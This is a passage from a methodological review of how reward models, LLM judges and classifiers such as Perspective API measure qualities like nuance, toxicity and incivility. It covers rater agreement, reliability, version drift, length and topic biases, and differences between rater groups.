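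Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea more directly. They used the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst, and two lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. One list distinguishes agency (words such as "success" and "skills") from communion ("love" and "friends"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts.

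The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If both groups of scores followed bell curves, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group only about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. The difference was clearer at the top of the rankings, where scores matter most for training. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

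The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words before reward-model training. They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that much training.

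The controlled experiment is good evidence that the base model causes part of the difference. It is less clear how much this matters for longer answers. A preference for "freedom" over "love" in reply to an odd question may have little effect on the scores of two paragraphs about voter ID, and the study did not test political answers. Still, a developer who changes the base model and keeps the same labels should check again what the scores favour. A prompted judge may inherit as much from its base model, because the developer gives it a rubric but no preference pairs that could reduce the difference.

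### Opinions made up on the spot

The labels may also be a weaker record of raters' preferences than developers assume. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that many raters have no settled preference for a reward model to learn. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly related from one interview to the next, as if many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. The distribution of answers also changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. In other experiments, people chose differently between treatments depending on whether the same risk was described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

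People also build opinions from whatever considerations come to mind, so a slightly different question produces a different opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call these constructed preferences and think they carry some information about what a person values, unlike answers from people with no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people had rated AI answers or prompts on a 100-point scale, for cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical items. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer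 can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. Labels for balance could be inconsistent for the same reason.

Of 44 PRISM cases, 57% were classified as having no real preference behind them and 32% as reflecting constructed preferences. These percentages are poor estimates of how common either problem is, because the set contained only ratings already known to be inconsistent. Some of the cases were also greetings, which few people have reason to care about. The PluriHarms result is more informative, although it comes from only three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons within those pairs.

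Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rater errors in PluriHarms were not random, and so would not average out over many raters, because the more consistent raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

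Even random answers would shrink the gap between the scores a reward model learns to give two answers. Suppose half of all raters have no view on the voter ID answers and choose at random, while 90% of the other half prefer the two-sided answer. Then 70% of all raters choose the two-sided answer, and the fitted gap is again 0.85. Among raters who have a view, it would be 2.2. The fitted gap would also be 0.85 if everyone had a view and 30% sincerely preferred the blunt answer. Asking some raters the same question twice would help to tell these cases apart, but it would not reveal raters who consistently use a word such as "nuanced" in different senses, as people from different cultures may do.

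### Noticing a topic and identifying a construct

A judge that agrees with human raters may still be responding to a text's topic rather than the quality in question. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, developed a check for this and applied it to AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model with 9 billion parameters. The task was to find texts that express the moral value of authority by taking a stance on obedience, order or a powerful person's fitness to rule.

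Pita splits the construct into components. Detection checks whether the topic is present, for example whether the text mentions a president. Distinction separates the construct from others with similar vocabulary, such as loyalty or equality. For authority, Pita adds appraisal, which checks whether the text takes a stance. An angry post that happens to mention a president would pass detection but fail appraisal.

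AMALIA first coded 748 Reddit comments, translated into Portuguese, using a single prompt that contained the whole definition. It then answered narrow yes-or-no questions about each component, and a fixed rule combined the answers on detection and appraisal. The questions on distinction served only to diagnose errors. If the model applied the definition when coding from the single prompt, the two methods should agree about equally well with human coders. The table gives their F1 scores.

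| Model | Whole definition | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 0.75 | 0.73 |

When given the whole definition, AMALIA appears to perform nearly as well as models many times its size. The separate questions reproduce only about half of that performance, and Pita concludes that the rest probably comes from shortcuts. In part of the corpus, AMALIA found authority in 46 texts where human coders had unanimously found none. A panel of language models attributed 36 of these errors to surface features such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of a powerful person.

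Another possible explanation is that AMALIA is bad at narrow questions. It answered yes to the detection question for only about 18% of texts, although half the texts in the corpus were marked positive by at least one human coder. If narrow questions are the problem, the low score in the second column is weaker evidence of how AMALIA handled the whole definition. But GPT-OSS did almost equally well both ways on the same texts, so the questions themselves can work.

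The method would suit nuance well. The detection test might check whether an answer mentions more than one view of voter ID laws, and the distinction test whether it offers more than politeness, length or hedging. The vague answer would probably pass the first test and should fail the second. Checking only agreement with human raters could miss the problem if few answers in the test set were vague.

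### Order, length, wording and family

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reversed the order of the answers given to judges that read both text and images, and found that some changed their verdicts much more than others. Developers can reduce this bias by running each comparison in both orders. A reward model typically scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its scores. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that, for this reason, five of the nine tests in one collection of judge biases do not apply to reward models.

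Length is a more persistent problem. *MM-JudgeBias* found that its judges were more vulnerable to length than to order, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites evidence that reward models favour longer answers too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how verbose judges and people found the same answers. The judges' ratings correlated 0.87 with length, and the people's 0.44. Length can therefore account for about 76% of the variation in the judges' ratings but only 19% in the people's (the squares of the correlations). A long answer isn't necessarily verbose, since explaining the ID rules of fifty states takes space. The judges seem to have rated something close to word count instead of style.

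According to the same study, using several judges does not help if they share a bias. The judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' questionnaire answers about themselves, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. A researcher with only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

The evidence on whether judges follow written rubrics is more worrying. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations while keeping the answers fixed. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor opposites despite a manual check, but this is unlikely to explain such a large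 shortfall.

Judges can also react to changes that should not matter. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini an original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a reworded version. Scores shifted more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text, and less when the rubric was short and simple. Gehrmann cites two studies in which adding detail to a judge's prompt had little effect on its performance. A judge can therefore be sensitive to phrasing and still rely mostly on its own idea of the quality, and both tendencies make it a worse measuring instrument.

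Judges may also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this in every judge it tested on medical questions, and the order in which answers were presented did not explain it. The size of the effect depended heavily on the measure. One GPT judge scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges scored them, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It apparently scored all answers strictly, but its own less so. Its answers were also the second best overall, so it had good reason to rank many of them highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a judge's preference for models from its own family may also partly reflect better answers.

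This bias is probably less of a problem for Anthropic's even-handedness test, where a Claude model grades pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a preference for Claude's style would favour neither. But if the judge and the tested model share a political blind spot, the judge might still miss that one answer gives a weak version of its side's case.

Much of this evidence comes from medical answers or from judges that also read images, so the exact figures may not hold for nuance or balance. But there is little reason to expect smaller biases, because a judge has less to go on when deciding whether an answer is nuanced than when checking a definite medical criterion, such as whether the answer recommends calling an ambulance.

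### Whether a written definition makes a better instrument

The best argument for language-model judges is that developers can see and change the definition the judge applies. Perspective API's toxicity classifier learned only from labels, so rewriting the public definition could not have changed its scores. With a judge, a developer who decides that a nuanced answer must state a condition can add that requirement to the rubric and rescore a million answers without collecting new labels. Critics can also object to a particular line of the rubric.

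Human raters can be more lenient than the written definition they apply. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the top level for factuality required an answer to be entirely accurate. Human raters gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, and one automated judge gave it to 12 of 118. Language-model judges pointed out specific errors in two of the answers that people had rated at the top. The raters seem to have followed an unwritten rule that small mistakes were acceptable. If the developer meant what the rubric said, the judge's disagreement with people may count in its favour.

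In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not with people. This may be partly because clearer wording cannot convey a convention that nobody has written down. The judges may also have been converging on a shared misreading, and agreement figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Training a classifier on labels still has advantages when the task is narrow. Gehrmann compared language-model judges with an older model trained specifically to predict whether an article supports a summary of it. The older model outperformed the judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed with each other on 89% of cases, compared with 73% agreement among human raters, which suggests that the two judges relied on similar cues. Newer models may have closed the gap, but it is still sensible to compare judges with a dedicated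 classifier.

A written definition is therefore useful mainly because developers can test whether the judge follows it. They could reverse a nuance rubric to reward one-sidedness, and check that the blunt answer about voter ID beats the two-sided one. They could also delete the sentence about how common fraud is, and check that the score under the original rubric falls. If the judge fails such tests, the published rubric describes what the developer wanted rather than what the score measures.

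Developers can edit a language-model judge's rubric without paying for new labels, but earlier test results do not automatically apply to the new version. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a prompt with reordered criteria or a new framing as effectively a new instrument, which needs its own reliability check.

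## Whether the scores are consistent and measure distinct qualities

Developers check a score by comparing it with other numbers. They usually start with the raters' labels, because a classifier cannot learn a quality from raters who apply it inconsistently.

### Agreement between raters

Krippendorff's alpha, which was at most 0.43 in the pilot studies for Jigsaw's attributes, corrects for agreement that arises by chance. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), a study of euphemisms, gives its general form:

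$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the raters disagree, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if the same labels were assigned at random. Raters in that study agreed about 72% of the time on whether a term was a euphemism, but alpha was only 0.415, because random labels would often have matched too.

Correcting for chance agreement lowers alpha more when a quality is rare. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 comments. If each tags 50 comments as nuanced, random labels would disagree about half the time, and alpha is about 0.80. If each tags only 10, random labels would disagree about 18% of the time, and alpha is about 0.45. *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English* (2019) reports a real case, in which English comments on LGBT topics got a lower alpha than other comments with the same raw agreement.

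Alpha depends partly on which texts the raters see. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that attributes such as reasoning and respect were rare in news comments, so they used an existing model to select more of the comments likely to show them. This saves money, but the resulting alpha may not apply to ordinary comments. The selection also tends to leave out good examples that the existing model doesn't recognise.

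Krippendorff suggested relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. The pilot figures are far below both thresholds, but they come from one pool of crowdworkers, and other raters might have agreed more. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for political arguments with an unstated part. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 under the same guidelines, mainly because different people rated different batches.

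Agreement between raters also depends on the subject of the text. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.67 for ratings of how trustworthy a sentence made Donald Trump seem. For groups such as women and environmentalists, no alpha exceeded 0.41 on any of the study's three dimensions (trust, sociability and competence). Raters scoring nuance could similarly barely agree on some topics, and a single alpha for all topics would not show this.

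Training raters improves their agreement to some extent. After the pilots, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues hired a small group of raters, gave them three 90-minute training sessions and held weekly meetings about difficult comments. The researchers report better agreement than conventional crowdsourcing achieves. The discussions may have cleared up misunderstandings, or the raters may have developed conventions that outsiders wouldn't share. A developer could find out which by giving the final written definition to a new group and comparing its labels with the old ones.

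Low agreement between individual raters also matters less if the developer averages many raters' scores. If two raters' judgements correlate at $r$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$, by the Spearman-Brown formula. With $r = 0.3$, three raters give 0.56 and ten give 0.81. *The FRENK Datasets* describes its individual raters' agreement as too low for even tentative conclusions. But on a sample of Slovene comments, the raters' majority label agreed fairly well with professional labels (alpha = 0.731).

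### How unreliability shrinks correlations

Unreliable scores make real relationships look weaker. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

The symbols $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose the true correlation between the nuance of answers about voter ID and how well readers understand the dispute afterwards is 0.8. If the nuance score has a reliability of 0.6 and the test of understanding has a reliability of 0.7, a researcher will see a correlation of about 0.8 × √0.42 = 0.52. Even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.65.

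Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This is valid only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both measures overrate longer texts, the shared error can raise the observed correlation, and dividing would inflate it further.

Scoring the same text repeatedly is a poor test of a classifier's reliability, because a frozen classifier normally gives the same score every time and would appear to have a reliability of 1. A developer learns more by rewording an answer without changing its content, or by retraining the classifier on labels from different raters, and then checking how much the score changes.

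### Scores that change between versions

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers use the prompts to test how readily language models produce toxic text.

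Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023. They report that 49% fewer prompts scored above 0.5, the threshold for toxic, but the counts in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give a fall of 46%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

The shift in scores was uneven, and it changed how language models ranked. HELM, a public comparison of language models, kept the toxicity scores each model's output received when the model was added, so it mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring the same output from all 37 models changed the share of text rated toxic for 13 of them and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. Its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, so it moved that far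 partly because many models were nearly tied.

Rescoring also changed the results of methods for making models less toxic. For one method, UDDIA, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when its outputs were rescored months after publication. Anyone who compared a new method's current scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from a change in the classifier.

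The newer version may well have been more valid, since Jigsaw retrained the classifier to correct its weaknesses, and slang changes. A developer who freezes a classifier to keep its scores consistent also keeps its mistakes. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers score a fixed set of texts every time they add a model, and rescore everything if those scores have changed. The same precaution would suit a company comparing the nuance of this year's model with last year's.

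Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to use it to rescore old text or score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. They warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could cause the same problem, because its model can change under the same name.

### Agreement with outside criteria

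A stable score may still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also compare scores with judgements that the developer had no part in collecting. For yes-or-no judgements they often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really have the quality) with recall (the share of texts with the quality that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

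Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil, and a classifier flags 140 tweets, of which 40 are uncivil. Precision is 40/140, or 29%, recall is 40/100, or 40%, and F1 is 0.33. F1 doesn't count the 800 civil tweets that the classifier correctly left unflagged, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 just because most tweets are civil.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin could get from Perspective in 2025 was also 0.33. Gervais's team tried every possible cutoff on tweets by members of Congress that people had coded for political incivility. How bad this score is depends on how common incivility was. If one tweet in five were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give an F1 of 0.33.

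Perspective did better when people applied its own definition. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), crowdworkers labelled random tweets using Jigsaw's wording, and Perspective reached an F1 of 0.63 with a tuned cutoff and an AUC of 0.86. The two F1 figures come from different tweets, so the mismatch between toxicity and incivility may not explain the whole gap.

#### Incivility on television news

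In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) chose 219 passages of about 200 words from 51 transcripts of PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox's *Hannity*. Two students rated each passage on four ten-point scales, such as rude to polite and calm to agitated. Their overall scores correlated between 0.65 and 0.86, depending on the pair of raters.

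Perspective's scores correlated 0.51 with the students' ratings of passages. For whole transcripts, Hede and colleagues compared the number of turns that a student had marked as uncivil with the number that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, and the correlation was only 0.29. Noise in the students' ratings explains little of why the correlation for passages was not higher. Even if every pair of students had agreed only as well as the worst pair, correcting for that noise with Spearman's formula would raise the correlation from 0.51 to just 0.57.

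Perspective also put the programmes in the wrong order. The students found Fox the least civil, then MSNBC, then PBS, while Perspective scored PBS as less civil than MSNBC. The students all attended one university, and their politics may have affected how they judged Fox, but this seems unlikely to explain why Perspective reversed PBS and MSNBC. Sarcasm is a better explanation. The students gave 7.5 out of 10 for incivility to a passage in which MSNBC mocked the White House for never finishing anything, while Perspective gave it 0.12.

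Another possible reason is the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe. If the limit already applied, Perspective processed less than half of a typical passage. But the limit can't be the only reason, because Perspective also ranked PBS as less civil when it scored the transcripts turn by turn.

Perspective was still useful for moderation. Only one of the passages that students rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5, so a moderator using that cutoff on similar passages would rarely have to review harmless text. Researchers comparing averages, however, need scores that distinguish mild incivility from none, and Perspective's scores hardly varied with the students' ratings when those ratings were below about six.

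#### Evidence in the score's favour

Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, asked people how often they were uncivil in political discussions online. Those who reported being uncivil also tended to write posts that Perspective marked as uncivil. This is useful convergent evidence, because a questionnaire and a text classifier are unlikely to make the same mistakes. However, it supports using the scores to compare people more than it supports trusting the score of a single post, because averaging over many posts can hide many individual errors.

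*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) scored politicians' incivility with GPT-4.1, then repeated the analysis with Perspective for 234 parties in 26 countries. Both instruments showed the same pattern of differences between parties, but the results about change over time and about weaker democracies appeared only with GPT-4.1. The paper attributes this to Perspective scoring toxicity too low in less widely used languages. That is plausible, but the disagreement alone does not show which instrument is wrong, and GPT-4.1 may have language problems of its own.

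### Telling one quality from another

Campbell and Fiske's way of checking for agreement and distinctness together is called the multitrait-multimethod test. Imagine that people and a classifier both score 500 answers for reasoning and nuance, with these invented correlations:

| | People: nuance | Classifier: reasoning | Classifier: nuance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
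| People: nuance | | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Classifier: reasoning | | | 0.90 |

In this example, the classifier's reasoning score predicts people's nuance ratings slightly better than its nuance score does, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.50. Taken alone, the 0.50 would look like modest support for the nuance score. The classifier's two scores also correlate 0.90 with each other, while people's ratings of the two qualities correlate only 0.50, so the classifier mostly fails to separate reasoning from nuance in the way people do.

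Kyrychenko and colleagues merged Perspective's reasoning and nuance scores because the two had a correlation of about 0.9. This correlation fills only the bottom right cell of the table, because nobody rated the same answers for reasoning and nuance by another method. It could come from the chatbots reasoning better in their more nuanced answers, from the overlap between the two definitions, or from a surface feature that raises both scores, such as length.

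Before merging the two scores, Kyrychenko and colleagues removed from each what it shared with the other, and found that the remainders predicted users' favourite answers about equally well. This does not establish that the scores measure distinct qualities, because two equally noisy measures of a single quality would give the same result, each containing some information about it that the other had missed. Readers' ratings of approval, fairness and bias also rose and fell together, so they too may not measure distinct qualities.

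Independent methods for checking a classifier's scores are hard to find because classifiers may share training data. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets correlated 0.85 with those of Detoxify, a free classifier, and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The 0.85 correlation is the weaker evidence that Perspective measures toxicity, because Detoxify's makers trained it on data that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, had published for its competitions. Detoxify could therefore have learned Jigsaw's mistakes as well as its definition of toxicity.

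Two scores with the same name may also measure different constructs. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) defines a constructive text as one that opposes hateful behaviour or supports its victims, and it lets coders mark a text as both constructive and hateful. An insulting defence of a victim could therefore count as constructive under this definition but not under Jigsaw's, which rules out disrespect. A low correlation between classifiers for these two qualities would not be evidence against the validity of either.

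### What the merged score predicts

Kyrychenko and colleagues used conversations from PRISM, in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked to 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, the person rated two to four answers. The researchers then tested which Perspective scores predicted which answer the person rated highest. The merged score for reasoning and nuance was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 1.036 (95% credible interval 0.888 to 1.185).

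In this kind of model (a logistic regression), the coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a score rises by 1, which here means from the bottom of the scale to the top. For a rise of 0.1, the odds are multiplied by:

$$e^{0.1 \times 1.036} \approx 1.11$$

The odds therefore rise by about 11% for each tenth of the scale, not by the 18% that the paper states. Kyrychenko and colleagues divided the 182% increase over the whole scale by ten, but the increases compound. Ten increases of 18% would multiply the odds by more than five, while the coefficient implies a factor of 2.8.

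An 11% increase in the odds is modest, raising an answer's chance of coming top from one in three to about 36%. Because the merged score is the product of two scores, it rises by 0.1 if, for example, both go from 0.80 to 0.86. The correct figure for the increase in the odds is about 8% in conversations where users could pick any subject, and 16% in those where they chose to discuss a controversial topic.

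The results for toxicity depend heavily on which outcome the score is used to predict. More toxic answers were more likely to come top (a coefficient of 0.729) but got lower ratings on average (−0.659, for the logarithm of the rating). Some toxic answers may have delighted a few users and annoyed the rest. The first estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.259 to 1.195. If it is accurate, a developer who recorded only which answer came top could end up rewarding toxicity, while one who used the ratings would penalize it. The coefficient for curiosity also changed sign in this way.

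Users' preferences are weak evidence that the merged score measures reasoning or nuance. People like answers for many reasons, and the score would predict their choices equally well if it measured some other quality they like.

### Length, formality and topic

Length is the most obvious of these reasons. Perspective tends to give longer texts higher bridging scores, and people often prefer longer answers. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not include length as a predictor, so it could account for some or even most of the link between the merged score and users' choices.

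A simple calculation shows how much difference it could make. Suppose that the merged score and users' preferences correlate 0.3, that length also correlates 0.3 with preferences, and that length correlates 0.7 with the score. The correlation between score and preference among answers of equal length is then:

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.3^2)}} \approx 0.13$$

Adjusting for length would remove more than half of the original correlation. Such an adjustment can remove too much, because stating conditions takes words. It is better to compare answers of the same length, as Robertson and colleagues did with forum posts.

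Topic is a less likely explanation for the PRISM result. Competing answers in a conversation responded to the same message, and normally only one could win, so a topic that raised all their scores would not explain which one won. The analysis also adjusted for some language models being more popular than others, which would remove part of the effect of a model's usual style.

Topic matters much more when a researcher compares texts about different things. Hede and colleagues cite an experiment in which Perspective gave "I am a blind person" a significantly higher toxicity score than "I am a tall person", a difference that must come from the one word that changed. Their own tests found that many words common in neutral news reports also raised the score, as did the names of many social groups. A programme could therefore score as uncivil because of the news it covered, which may partly explain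 PBS's result.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues tried to limit the effects of length and topic when they chose comments to label. In later batches they set a minimum and maximum length, and dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" because Canadian politics took up so much of the data. This makes it harder for a classifier to learn that long comments, or comments about one country, are the well-reasoned ones, but it may still have learned some other shortcut.

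A developer can easily test whether formality affects a nuance score by rewriting a text in a more formal style. "Yes, if the state issues the ID free and brings it to people who cannot travel" could become "Such a requirement is acceptable provided that the state issues identification without charge and delivers it to persons unable to travel." The position and the conditions are the same, so a valid nuance score should barely change. The formal version is also longer, so the developer would need a third version, casual but equally long, to separate the effect of formality from that of length.

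## How scores vary across languages, cultures and groups

If a nuance score rises with formality, it favours whoever writes most formally, and a comparison between lawyers and teenagers will partly compare their styles. Such comparisons are sound only if texts with the same amount of a quality get the same expected score whatever group or language they come from. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance:

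$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid Q = q,\, G = g] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid Q = q] \quad \text{for every } q \text{ and } g$$

Here $S$ is the score, $Q$ is the true amount of the quality, and $G$ is the group or language. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a stricter definition from 1993, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average. A score that was right on average in both English and Hindi but much noisier in Hindi would not meet this definition.

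There are also weaker forms. Suppose the score is roughly $a_g + b_g q$, where each language has its own starting point $a_g$ and slope $b_g$. If only the starting points differ, every German text might score 0.1 too high. A filter with a single cutoff would then treat the two languages differently, but using the score as a reward might not, because training usually compares answers to the same prompt and the extra 0.1 cancels out. Differences in slope do affect training. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.7 between the two-sided and blunt answers about voter ID favoured the two-sided one by a factor of about 1,100. If the slope were half as steep in German, the gap would be 0.35 and the factor about 33.

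### Three ways to get the same gap

Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 comments as toxic on forum A and 30 of 100 on forum B. At least three situations could produce these numbers.

| Cause | What the forums contain | Why the classifier flags more on B |
|---|---|---|
| The texts differ | 20 insults on A, 30 on B | It flags exactly the insults |
| The raters' standards differ | 20 insults and 10 harmless uses of swearing on each | It learned from local labels, and only B's raters counted swearing as toxic |
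| The instrument errs | 20 insults on each, and everyone agrees which they are | It also flags 10 harmless comments on B that contain a dialect word |

A researcher could distinguish these cases by asking a panel from each forum to rate the comments from both. If the texts differ, both panels will find 20 toxic comments on A and 30 on B. If standards differ, A's panel will find 20 on each forum and B's panel will find 30 on each. If the instrument is wrong, both panels will find 20 on each.

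Different standards violate invariance only if "toxic" is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere, in which case the scores are not comparable. If it means offensive by local standards, the classifier in the second row is measuring what it should.

### Which raters find more text toxic

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each comment. The table shows how some of the raters' characteristics changed their odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other characteristics constant.

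| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If people who are not LGBTQ+ called 20% of comments toxic, otherwise similar LGBTQ+ people, with odds 1.64 times as high, would call about 29% toxic. That is a substantial difference, but the researchers deliberately chose contested comments. Half had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range where raters in a pilot had disagreed most. On ordinary comments the groups would probably differ by fewer percentage points.

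Raters' beliefs can matter more than their demographic group. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions about their attitudes. The higher they scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. Black and white raters differed much less, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

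Part of the −0.57 may follow almost by definition. The scale measures beliefs such as denial of racial inequality, and the writer of one of the posts asked why there is no white history month. Someone who shares the resentment in such a post is unlikely to call it racist. Labels for balance also have this problem, since a person who thinks voter ID laws are obviously justified may see an answer that supports them as accurate rather than one-sided.

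The links were much weaker for posts in African American English. Raters' racist beliefs correlated 0.09 with their ratings of racism, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative raters found the posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and racist. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those from people low in them. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), so this is only weak evidence that Perspective reflects one group's views more than the other's.

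Members of the group that a text attacks may rate it as more or less toxic than outsiders do, depending on the group. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asians. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by shifting them all in one direction.

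Some apparent group differences may also come from a few unusual individuals. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed a dataset of offensiveness ratings and found that no rater characteristic had an effect on its own once the model gave each rater their own baseline. Most of the remaining effects came from features of the text. However, hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. An earlier analysis of the same dataset had found group effects, and the new paper suggests this may be because that analysis did not include individual baselines.

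#### How many raters a comparison needs

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, with unusually many ratings for each conversation. In the first set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless raters. In the second, people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

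Even 104 raters are too few to compare groups precisely on a single conversation. The smaller set includes ratings from 22 Latine and 25 white raters. If half of each group called a conversation unsafe, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Comparisons over all 350 conversations are more precise, but with the usual three to five raters per text, researchers could learn almost nothing about group differences.

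Trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of the smaller set. Experts chose unsafe where the crowd chose safe on 30% of the set, and the reverse happened on 4%. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an older study of hate speech in which amateurs flagged more text than experts did. So hiring experts doesn't make labels consistently stricter or more lenient, and a developer still has to decide whether the score should reflect expert judgement.

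#### Comparisons between countries

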